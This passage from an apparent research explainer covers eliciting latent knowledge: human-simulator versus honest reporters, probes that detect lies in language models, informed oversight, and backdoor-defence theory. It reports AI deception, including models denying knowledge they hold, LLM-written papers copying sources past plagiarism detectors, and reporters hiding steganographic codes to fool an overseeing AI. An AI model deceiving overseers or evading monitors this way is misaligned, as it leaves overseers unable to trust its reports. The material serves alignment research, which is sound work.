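Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a translator must read one in every thousand of the predictor's n variables, which takes n/1,000 steps. If the training questions are easy, the simulator might need a billion steps regardless of the predictor's size. The translator is then faster for any predictor with fewer than a trillion variables. With ten trillion variables, the translator needs ten billion steps, and the penalty favours the simulator.

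The result is different if the questions become harder as the predictor grows. A larger predictor can anticipate subtler events, and a simulator might have to search through more possible explanations to recognise them from the video. If the search takes n/100 steps, the translator is ten times faster at every size. There would then be no crossing point, and the time penalty would work without a limit on the predictor's size.

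This depends on finding the right training questions. If people can answer a question with a little thought, a simulator can answer it with little computation too. Other questions are too hard to help either reporter. For example, if the video shows an encrypted message, the predictor may be no better than a person at recovering the text, so the translator has nothing to reuse. Useful questions fall between these extremes: the predictor has already computed the answer, the people labelling the data have a reliable way to know it, and a simulator cannot reach it with less computation than the translator needs.

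Christiano and colleagues do not rule out a data set with these properties. They add that honesty would not have to be the fastest overall strategy, because if the fastest reporter used direct translation somewhere in its computation, developers might be able to extract that part.

Comparing answers across situations could make the simulator's task harder. If two nearly identical plans both tamper with the camera but only one does so visibly, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably describing what a person would notice. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across all the comparisons the owner might make. This takes extra computation, but the amount may depend on how thoroughly people can check, not on the size of the predictor. If so, there is again a crossing point, at a larger predictor size.

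A related proposal penalises the reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late, or "downstream". Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but a human simulator also needs the rest of the video, because the rip changes what the owner will believe.

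The counterexample is a very competent thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. After the tampering, it is possible to predict that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or the owner will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty may favour it.

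### How complex an honest translation can be

The argument about crossing points assumes that the correct translation can become very complicated. Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, points out that this could make the problem intractable, because no training method can find an arbitrarily complex reporter. He describes three levels of difficulty, which depend on what counts as knowledge.

Under the most demanding definition, the predictor knows everything that could be inferred from its internal state, however long the inference takes. If the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is arranged, the reporter has to work out how they will fall. Such a reporter would know far more than the predictor knows in any ordinary sense.

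At the next level, the predictor knows only what a reasonably short and fast program could work out from a record of its computation. Demski's illustration is a book that explains a sorting algorithm. A programmer who owns a readable copy can use the algorithm, and a programmer who owns an encrypted copy cannot. He suggests a formal condition for what he calls L-knowledge:

K + log T < L,

where K is the program's length, T is its running time and L is a chosen threshold. With logarithms to base 2, a program of 1,000 bits that runs for about a million steps (2^20) scores 1,020. The program may decline to answer in situations where the predictor lacks the information, but otherwise it has to be right every time. A translation that is correct 95% of the time does not count.

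The formula penalizes slow programs only lightly, since doubling the running time adds only one to the score. Trying 2^100 encryption keys would add only about 100 to a program's score, although no computer could finish the job. The correct program may also be hard to find even if it is easy to run.

The least demanding level requires the predictor to know that it has the knowledge. Demski imagines a person who believes that water consists of tiny demons but makes all of a chemist's predictions. A slightly different version of this person could give the chemist's account, but the person does not know that. Demski suggests that deception requires knowing that one could have told the truth. A method that worked only at this level might therefore prevent deliberate deception much more easily. It would miss some of the misleading answers that count as deception here, because a human simulator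 does not have to know that it could have answered differently. Demski did not have a formal definition for this level.

Christiano replied that the translator's complexity may be modest relative to the predictor's even if it has no absolute limit. He saw some hope that, if a predictor represents only the facts it uses to predict well, the translator need not be more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus a term that depends on the human's model of the world. His example was a translator with 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. Training both together might then take few more resources than training the predictor alone.

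This reply suggests that an honest reporter can be short relative to the predictor, but the crossing point remains. A translator at 0.1% of the predictor's length grows with the predictor, so it becomes longer than a fixed-length simulator once the predictor is more than 1,000 times as long as the simulator.

Critics also doubt that Christiano's definition of knowledge covers everything the owner needs. A predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the walls without ever calculating whether the diamond is inside. The reporter would then have to do that calculation, and across all possible questions such calculations can become arbitrarily complicated. The definition may also be too narrow in the case that matters most, when a screen covers the camera. Events behind the screen may then have no effect on the forecast, so a predictor that ignores them can predict just as well.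 These objections are weaker if the owner has only a few fixed questions. It is possible to limit the complexity of answering any one question by breaking it into simpler ones that can be answered directly from the predictor's variables.

### Probes on models that give false answers

Experiments can show whether the translation is short in current models. The simplest kind of reporter is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of the numbers that one layer of a network produces (its activations). A probe can recover the truth only if the network represents it in a very accessible form.

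Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer truthfully in some contexts and falsely in others. They trained eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

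The researchers then trained probes to predict Alice's answers. Such a probe could learn to detect either what is true or what the model is about to say, since these are the same for Alice. They differ on Bob's questions, which therefore show which one the probe learned. The key test was made harder by training the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

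The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe closes:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on Alice's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap when only the name changed, and 75% when the questions also became harder. In the harder test, the average floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.79. These results are good evidence that the models still represented the truth while giving false answers, but the method falls well short of a reliable reporter.

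The share of the gap recovered varied by subject, from 40% on science questions to 81% on addition. It also depended on the labels. One method that makes little use of labels looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all of Alice's and Bob's questions.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what normal activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones. Without any examples of false answers, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It may have done so partly by detecting the name Bob, because the name and the false answers always appeared together.

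These results suggest that a short translator exists for simple facts in fairly small models. The main figures are averages over all the models, so they do not show whether translation gets harder as models get larger. The false answers came from a small adjustment to a model that already had the relevant knowledge, and this may have left its original representation of the truth intact. A predictor that had learned an unfamiliar way of describing the world could be much harder to translate.

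Later work has found similar signals under favourable conditions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that distinguished true statements from unambiguous lies with 94% accuracy, using one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies probes to Chinese models whose censorship was not created for an experiment. It compares ten instructions and every layer of each model to choose a configuration. An owner making this choice would need some questions with known answers, which are scarce in the cases where a reporter matters most.

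The most recent evidence is less encouraging about whether a simple reporter learns the right thing. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) tested probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four language models. In the hardest part of the benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew. On these denials, the benchmark's standard probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.12, which means it usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than actual lies.

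Al Zami and colleagues then tried directions that need no labelled lies. They had the model play honest and deceptive characters and took the difference between its average activations in the two roles. A published version of this direction had previously been tested on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It scored only 0.148 on the denials when they rebuilt it for the 70-billion-parameter model. Model size may not have caused the failure, because the earlier tests did not include such denials. Adding characters who falsely claim ignorance improved the score, but mainly because the new direction responded to phrases such as "I do not know", whether or not they were true.

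Wording is an easy shortcut in this data. A rule that calls every denial of knowledge a lie has an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. A probe that learned this rule would fail in the same way as the human simulator, because a simple rule would fit the available cases and the score would not show that it was the wrong one.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers compared 60 questions that the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They made the model give the same denial after every question, so the replies did not differ between the two sets. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Some models therefore contain an accessible signal of whether they know an answer, although finding it took a carefully designed comparison.

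Even a probe that ranks answers well may miss most lies when it is set to flag few honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, setting the cutoffs to flag only 1% of honest answers in each data set. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Such experiments also need to establish that the model had the information. Al Zami and colleagues report that Cooney and others (2026) found that models trained to lie often do not hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. Detectors based on activations did much worse on new models whose beliefs the researchers had verified, but a judge that read the models' written reasoning remained accurate.

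## Assistants that help the overseer know what the model knows

Reading a predictor's internal state is one way to learn what it has worked out. Christiano posed the wider problem in 2016 and called it informed oversight. An overseer can reliably reward good answers only by knowing everything relevant that the model knew when it produced them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the aim as training a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

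According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), knowing what the model knows is enough to rule out misalignment, provided the overseer also judges correctly. For example, if a model proposes a plan, the overseer can ask about its main side effects. The model either describes them or decides to hide them, and the decision to hide them would appear in its reasoning. The principle does not cover harm that the model failed to foresee, and the paper leaves open whether the principle will work in practice.

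An overseer could avoid the problem by rejecting every answer they do not understand. In the chemical plant, they would have to reject a valve setting that has worked a thousand times if nobody knew why it worked. Much of a capable predictor's value may come from answers like this.

### Why a smarter overseer can still be misled

An overseer can be more capable than a model and still not know everything the model knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y), while the output's true value is U(y). If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make, A can do no better than to maximize U(y). But A may have thoughts while choosing y that never occur to B, in which case B's estimate may be worse than A's.

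Suppose B wants part of a correct solution to a large Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. A solves the puzzle and gives B ten digits. B can find solutions too, but most of them don't contain those ten digits, so B cannot tell whether A's digits belong to a solution.

Another example uses a one-way function O, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. B wants a string of the form O(111x), where x can be anything. A chooses an x, puts 111 in front of it and applies O. B sees only the result and would have to search through the possible values of x to check that it has this form.

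In both examples, A can solve the problem by showing its work, because B can quickly check a full Sudoku solution or a value of x. A cannot do this when B wants something to be absent. Suppose B wants a string that is not O(111x) for any short x. A is supposed to pick a string at random, but B cannot tell a random string from a forbidden one that A built on purpose. A could also prove that a picture of a cat contains a hidden message by decoding it, but A has no short proof that a picture contains none. B then needs A to provide evidence against A's own output, even though A benefits if B accepts it.

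Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* develops Christiano's example of plagiarism. An agent has to write an original analysis using a library so large that the overseer can look at only a small part of it. The agent can easily copy a book, but the overseer might have to search most of the library to discover which one.

Something similar happens with current systems. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the researchers whose work had been used confirmed these cases. None of the 12 acknowledged its source, and they had got past built-in plagiarism detectors. The true share may be higher, since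 the experts may have missed some copying. But the study does not establish whether the models had the information that they were copying, so some of these cases may not be deception as defined here.

### Fines for concealment and rewards for explanation

Saunders proposes checking a few books at random and imposing a fine large enough to make copying unprofitable on average. If p is the chance of detection, r is the reward for undetected copying and F is the fine, copying has an expected reward of

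(1 − p) × r − p × F.

This is negative when F is greater than r × (1 − p) / p. If the overseer checks 100 books in a library of a million, p is 1 in 10,000 and the fine must exceed 9,999 times the reward.

The required fine grows quickly with the amount of information needed to expose the deception. Suppose that only one n-bit string would reveal what the model is hiding, and the overseer guesses at random. Each guess succeeds with probability 2^−n, so the fine must be about a million times the reward for n = 20 and about 10^30 times for n = 100. The scheme is therefore practical only if a short clue can expose the model. An agent that learns by trial and error may also copy thousands of times before it is first fined.

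Large fines also have side effects. An agent that has not read the whole library might accidentally write something that resembles an existing book. To reduce this risk, it may analyse an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, even if analysing Shakespeare would be more valuable. It also has an incentive to choose work in which accidental copying would be hard to detect.

Another approach is to reward the agent for explaining itself. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers Christiano's suggestion to make the reward the sum of the overseer's rating of the agent's action and the informativeness of its explanation. This can backfire when an honest explanation lowers the rating. Suppose an action looks worth 8 points, but an explanation would reveal that it is worth only 2. If the explanation earns 3 points, the agent gets 5 points for explaining honestly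 and 8 for staying silent.

Saunders suggests rating each plan before reading its explanation, using what the overseer learned from earlier explanations, and giving a bonus only for new information. The first time the agent reveals the trick, it gets 8 points for the plan and a bonus of 3, for a total of 11. If it proposes the same plan again, it gets 2 points and no bonus. Since each plan is a separate episode, the agent gains nothing by saving its explanations for later.

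This requires explanations that help the overseer recognise similar tricks in future. The agent might also learn to carry out a trick before it learns to explain it, and the overseer could not detect the problem in the meantime. A comment on the Arbital page adds that rewarding an agent for information can lead it to choose actions because there is a lot to explain about them.

### Universality: a formal condition for informed oversight

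In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to define what it means for an overseer to know everything that a computation knows. The overseer may be a team of people and assistants, and Christiano treats its answers to questions as its beliefs.

A computation may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 if the number had a divisor other than 1 and itself, one could say the program knows the number is prime. One could also assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers strong. The main restriction is that the procedure for ascribing beliefs must not do the difficult computation itself.

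The definition compares three sets of expectations. E belongs to a judge who is considering whether to trust the arrangement, E_A to the overseer and E_C to the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)].

If the overseer dominates the predictor, the judge keeps trusting the overseer's estimate of X even after learning the beliefs ascribed to the predictor. Suppose the judge learns that the overseer puts the chance of a leak at 10%, while the beliefs ascribed to the predictor put it at 60%. Under dominance, the judge's own estimate is 10%. A judge who would raise the estimate to 30% thinks the predictor has information the overseer missed.

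An overseer is universal for a class of computations if it dominates every computation in the class. Informed oversight follows fairly directly from universality. The judge never has a reason to trust the agent's beliefs over the overseer's, so an agent that chooses the plan the overseer rates highest is choosing the plan the judge should also consider best.

Nobody could meet a requirement that the overseer become more accurate about everything, because even a true fact can move some beliefs in the wrong direction. For instance, an engineer who learns that a tank has passed inspection becomes more confident in it, even if it is about to leak.

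Christiano's version depends on the judge, so the overseer must know any fact that the judge knows. One reader pointed out that no overseer could meet this requirement for a random number the judge had just thought of, and Christiano agreed that he would like a definition without it. The judge's trust can also be misplaced, since a computation may fool the overseer through a lucky guess. Christiano considers trust sufficient because the original worry was an argument that something would go wrong, and a universal overseer would remove the grounds for that argument.

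### What a limit on the predictor contributes

Some computations have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs, so no fixed overseer can dominate them all. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's power depend on the complexity of the computation, and he hopes the overseer needs to be only slightly more powerful than the computation. One of his targets involves idealised teams of people who delegate questions to one another. He wants a team with a budget of kn to dominate a team with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 3 and the same ratio held for predictors, an overseer with a budget of three trillion steps could dominate any predictor limited to one trillion. Christiano does not prove that such a k exists.

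The limit has to cover the search for a predictor as well as the predictor itself, because someone who searches through enough computations may find one that fools the overseer. Christiano therefore applies the condition to the whole process, which for a trained model means the training and each later run. Capping only the model's size leaves out the training. By this measure, even the smallest circuit that predicts well could be hard to oversee, since finding it might take an enormous search.

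In practice, the overseer could give its assistants access to the predictor. The assistants might read a transcript of the predictor's computation, or developers might train them alongside it with shared parameters and activations. The assistants would then not have to rediscover everything the predictor had learned, but they would still have to interpret what it had learned.

How hard it is for an overseer to learn what a model knows depends on how the model reasons. Christiano imagines searching for programs that predicted well in the past and asks what an overseer would need in order to understand them. The easiest programs to understand make short deductions from general rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer who can see the training data can check that the rules explain it and then repeat the deductions.

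A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to understand. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano hopes that this takes little more work than finding the simulation. The search selected the simulation because it explained facts about people and objects, so the simulation must already encode part of the connection.

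He also describes a program whose reasoning is more alien. To forecast whether the stock market will rise, it fills in a large table in which each entry is meant to represent the probability that two statements are both true. Known facts constrain the entries. The program selects the table with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from the whole table) among those that satisfy certain mathematical conditions. It then reads its forecast from one cell.

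If the forecasts in the table are good, the other cells may also contain useful information about the world. An overseer who trusted only the forecasts would miss this information, and the cells are not labeled. There may be no understandable argument for why the method works, or the argument may be much longer than the method.

Christiano suggests that the overseer could infer what the table means from its success. One explanation would need separate claims that the entries obey the known facts and that the forecasts are accurate. Another might explain both with the single claim that the real world tends to match tables with large determinants when the rows have a certain meaning. A careful reasoner should prefer the second explanation if it is simpler. Christiano calls the discussion speculative.

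His main concern is opaque computations that "just work". A limit on description length would not exclude them, since the program that fills in the table has a very short description. He is less worried about programs that design other programs, because an overseer who knows what the designer knows can understand why the designer expected the new program to work.

### Three ways to get better labels for the SmartVault

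The same difficulty appears in the SmartVault, where the owner needs training labels that distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider three proposals, each meant to fix the one before it.

The first is the arrangement from the example with 100 software flaws, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer and labels the result. A reporter that checks every flaw still matches the operator's labels. Real operators could usually think of far more tricks than any reporter could check, but the reporter does not have to check them all. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, it must have identified the flaw that the operator used. A dishonest reporter that reasons as well as it can with human concepts should then identify the flaw too. If the predictor misses the flaw, the honest reporter also gives the wrong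 answer. The training data therefore contains no case that favours the honest reporter over the dishonest one.

The dishonest reporter still misses tampering that no operator understands, such as a plan that corrupts the camera's memory using an obscure fact about transistors. A human operator could exploit this fact only by accident and would be as surprised as the observer, so a reporter that predicts the operator's account would answer that nothing was wrong.

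The second proposal uses AI assistants to improve the operator's understanding. The assistants suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume that they do this honestly and as well as the available computation allows, but the assistants may still not be able to keep up with the predictor. Training adjusts the predictor in whatever way reduces its errors, whereas the assistants have to improve human understanding through steps that people can follow. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to produce the same knowledge with the same amount of computation.

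For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible but do not claim to have proved it. Groups of people doing science might be able to learn anything that training can, with similar resources.

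A limit on the predictor would help in the following case, which uses invented numbers. Training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and explaining what it has learned takes 500, but developers will use only 10 on assistants. The operator then learns only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates this partly informed operator would answer every training question correctly.

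A smaller predictor does not help if the computation needed to train it, the computation needed to explain it, and the budget for assistants all shrink in proportion. With a tenth of the training computation, the explanation would take 50 units and the budget would be 1. A limit helps if small predictors are disproportionately easy to explain, or if the budget for assistants stays the same. If the budget stayed at 10 units and explaining a predictor took five times as much computation as training it, developers could explain a predictor trained with 2 units. That is 98% less training computation than the original used, so the predictor would probably perform much worse.

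The third proposal, imitative generalization, uses a training process to choose what people should believe. The process learns what a person with assistants would predict after adopting each possible change to their model of the world. It then searches for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes the person considers improbable. This is meant to give the person the best model that the predictor's training budget could have found, instead of whatever science can discover within that budget.

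But the best model may have no variables for the concepts that people care about, such as the diamond or the robber. The training process could also keep a variable called "diamond" but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed. The operator would predict the video well but still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

People might be able to work out the connection once they had the model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for the universe from aliens who are simulating it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but only a few to understand it once they could run it and watch themselves walking around. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope, because they want to explain how people would recognise the right connection in any model they might receive. Without such an explanation,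 the operator again faces two reporters that fit the data and needs a regularizer to choose between them.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) argues that if a person can understand an AI model's concepts through a linear translation, the person's beliefs match the features they are judging, and their feedback is no longer ambiguous. The argument assumes that a correct translation is available, which imitative generalization cannot guarantee.

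### Whether the assistants' budget keeps the simulator complex

Assistants might help a length penalty select the honest reporter even if they cannot explain everything. In the earlier invented example, a direct translator for a predictor with n variables took 1,000,000 + 2n bits, so it became longer than the simulator, which took a fixed 21,000,000 bits, when n passed 10 million.

One reader of the SmartVault report questioned whether the simulator's length would stay fixed as the predictor grows. With assistants, the simulator has to imitate a person who has learned as much as the available computation allows. A larger predictor would come with more computation for assistants, so the simulator should grow too.

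Suppose that this adds a bits to the simulator for each variable in the predictor. The two reporters are then equally long when

1,000,000 + 2n = 21,000,000 + an, or n = 20,000,000 / (2 − a).

If a is 1, the crossing point doubles to 20 million variables. If a is 2 or more, the length penalty favours the translator however large the predictor becomes.

Christiano agreed that assistants could have this effect but gave two reasons for doubt. First, the complexity of the best understanding people can reach by doing science may have an upper limit. For example, if the simulator could never exceed 100 million bits, the translator would be longer than the simulator for any predictor with more than 49.5 million variables.

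Second, he expects the assistants to share their parameters with the predictor, because training many separate parameters would take much longer. The assistants then might not add much complexity to the predictor's. If the simulator could reuse what the assistants and the predictor had in common, *a* would be close to zero and the crossing point would stay near 10 million.

Christiano was more hopeful about a penalty on computing time. Developers may need only a few carefully labelled examples to rule out dishonest reporters, so they can use a lot of computation on each. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 billion runs, and that assistants use the equivalent of a million runs to help label each of 1,000 examples. The labelling takes a billion runs, only 1% of the training. A simulator would have to find a way to reach the same answers with less computation, whereas a translator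 could reuse the predictor's own inferences. He did not consider this a difference in kind, and said he had no strong views on the matter.

### Reporters that must be useful to a second AI

Assistants can also judge a reporter without helping anyone understand the world. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault report, held a contest for new proposals. It received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Many of the winners proposed training a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI.

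Of the two reporters, only the direct translator's answers change when a hacked camera hides a theft. Developers might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

A dishonest reporter can exploit this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. When the video fits several stories, the reporter picks one at random and answers as if it were true. Its answers vary, but they do not describe what happened.

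A second AI could test whether the variation is informative. For example, it might try to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter would earn more reward for better guesses. Honest answers seem to convey information about the activations in a simple form. The randomly chosen stories also depend on the activations, but recovering the activations from them may take too much computation. The proposal is most plausible if the second AI has limited computing power, because a more powerful one might decode the stories.

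The reporter can get around this by hiding a code in its answers (steganography). If an answer has 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit, the choice of words can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages, whatever the reporter says about the diamond. The reporter can also encode information in arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. Both methods require little computation and can carry more information than honest answers would.

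Contestants suggested allowing only short, fixed answers, such as yes or no, and requiring the answers to different questions to be consistent. This makes hidden codes much harder to use, but the reporter could still encode a message in which complete, consistent story it tells. For instance, events on the far side of the Moon have no connection to the diamond, so the reporter could choose any events there to encode its message.

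Developers could exclude irrelevant questions, but tampering creates relevant questions that the video cannot settle. If someone may have hacked the camera, many different accounts of the room fit the same video. The reporter could then make even its answer to "has anyone tampered with the camera?" part of the code, choosing whichever answer most helps the second AI, whether or not it is true. The Alignment Research Center considers it a substantial extra assumption that the reporter can do this, because encoding a message in a consistent story may be too hard. It awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection could defeat.

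Another group of entries reversed the idea and penalised reporters that are useful for predicting people. A human simulator contains a model of the owner, so a second AI that reads its activations should find it easier to predict the owner's behaviour. However, a simulator can be scrambled so that it still answers questions but doesn't help with any other task. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

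Some prizewinners instead proposed compressing the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed version would hold enough information to answer the questions but not enough to reconstruct the video, which a human simulator needs. But the compressor could simulate the owner itself and pass on only the owner's conclusions. In its simplest form, this would require listing every possible state of the world, and the Alignment Research Center is unsure whether a practical version exists. It expects a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate the owner in others.

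The random stories and the scrambled simulator are dangerous mainly when simulating the owner is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. A limit on the predictor's size could make honest translation the simpler and faster option, and a code or a scrambling procedure would add to the simulator's length. Developers would still have to set the length penalty high enough to outweigh the extra reward a reporter could earn from the second AI by using a code.

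## Hidden triggers in functions of limited complexity

The arguments about small circuits and honest reporters are not proofs, but the effect of limiting complexity has been proved for a simpler problem. In this problem, an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on one secret input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. Such a flaw is called a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem as a game between the attacker and a defender, who has to recognise the trigger when it arrives.

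Suppose a contractor supplies the chemical plant with a function that reads forty yes-or-no sensors and outputs "open the valve" or "keep it shut". The engineers know that the function belongs to some class F, such as all circuits below a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D, which sets how often each combination of readings occurs.
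2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but the two may disagree on a random input from D with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender has the function's full description and can run it on further inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

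The defender sees the input because finding a backdoor without it can be infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and others showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect from the model's description alone. But the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that overseers may not need to rule out backdoors in advance. They can check each input as it arrives and intervene if it looks like a trigger.

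### Why chance picks the trigger

If attackers could choose the trigger, defenders could not in general do better than random guessing. An attacker would find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they differ as the trigger, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

The attacker must also choose f before learning the trigger, because otherwise they could escape detection by removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. Suppose the functions in the class each open the valve on exactly one combination of readings, and all combinations are equally likely. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that opens the valve only on the trigger and an f\* that opens it only on some other random combination. However the coin landed, the defender would receive a function that opens the valve on one random combination, together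 with an unrelated input, so they could not tell which function they had.

In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to f first. The trigger will then almost certainly be a combination for which f keeps the valve shut, so f\* has to open it. A defender who rejects every input that opens the valve wins almost every time, because a random input has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of opening it.

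### VC dimension and the rarity of the trigger

The relevant measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs.

For example, take all rules of the form "sound the alarm if the pressure is above t". For a single reading of 5, the alarm sounds for some values of t and not for others, so the VC dimension is at least 1. For readings of 3 and 7, no value of t sounds the alarm at 3 but not at 7, and the same problem arises with any other pair, so the VC dimension is exactly 1. Rules of the form "sound the alarm if the pressure is between a and b" can produce all four combinations of alarm and no alarm for two readings. With three readings, no such rule sounds the alarm for the lowest and highest but not the middle one, so the VC dimension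 is 2.

A limit on description length also limits the VC dimension. If every function in a class fits in B bits, the class has at most 2^B functions. Producing every combination of outputs on d inputs takes 2^d functions, so the VC dimension is at most B. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, without a limit on computing time, the defender's prospects depend almost entirely on the product of the VC dimension d and the permitted disagreement ε. The best confidence that a defender can guarantee lies between

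1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

except that it never falls below ½, because the defender can always guess. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the bounds are as follows.

| Share of inputs on which f and f\* may disagree (ε) | Some defender wins with probability at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
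| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

Defence is therefore possible when ε is small compared with 1/d. If the VC dimension is ten times smaller, the same guarantee holds against alterations that affect ten times as many inputs.

Rarer misbehaviour is easier to catch because the defender relearns the function from examples. The defender runs the function they received on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the results, and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the received function's output. If f\* differs from f on very few inputs, most samples contain none of them, so the learned functions approximate f even though the defender never had access to it.

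With d = 1,000 and ε = 1 in 1,000,000, the proof uses samples of 200,000 inputs. The probability that a sample includes an input on which f and f\* disagree is at most 20%. If a sample includes no such input, the best known prediction method is wrong about a random input with probability at most d divided by 200,001, or about 0.5%. The samples are independent, so a vote over a few thousand of them makes it very unlikely that the ones containing a disagreement decide the result. Prediction errors may recur from sample to sample, so the proof triples the 0.5%, which gives the 1.5% chance of losing in the table.

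Larger samples would improve the predictions but be more likely to include altered outputs. The VC dimension matters because of this trade-off. In a class with a large VC dimension, the attacker can find many inputs whose outputs are independent of one another, so a change to one output can't be detected from the others.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of sensors and of 1/δ. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender succeeds whenever ε is below some similarly modest threshold.

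A class is efficiently defendable if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in it from random examples. The defender uses the same vote but replaces the slow algorithm with the efficient one. Learning here has the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) definition, under which the algorithm must find a function with a small error rate most of the time.

The converse is false, at least for contrived classes. Suppose a class contains 2^n functions, each an independent random table of outputs. No efficient algorithm can learn such a table. But any two tables disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no suitable f\* to choose, and the defender wins by accepting everything. If the class also allows each function one openly listed exception, the defender can still win by checking whether the input is on the list. These tables take exponential space, but Christiano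 and colleagues conjecture that some class of efficiently computable functions is also a counterexample.

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree checks one sensor at a time, using each reading to choose the next sensor, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all combinations of readings are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different sensors applies to a fraction 2^−k of inputs. The defender only has to follow the tree once and reject the input if it reaches a very deep leaf.

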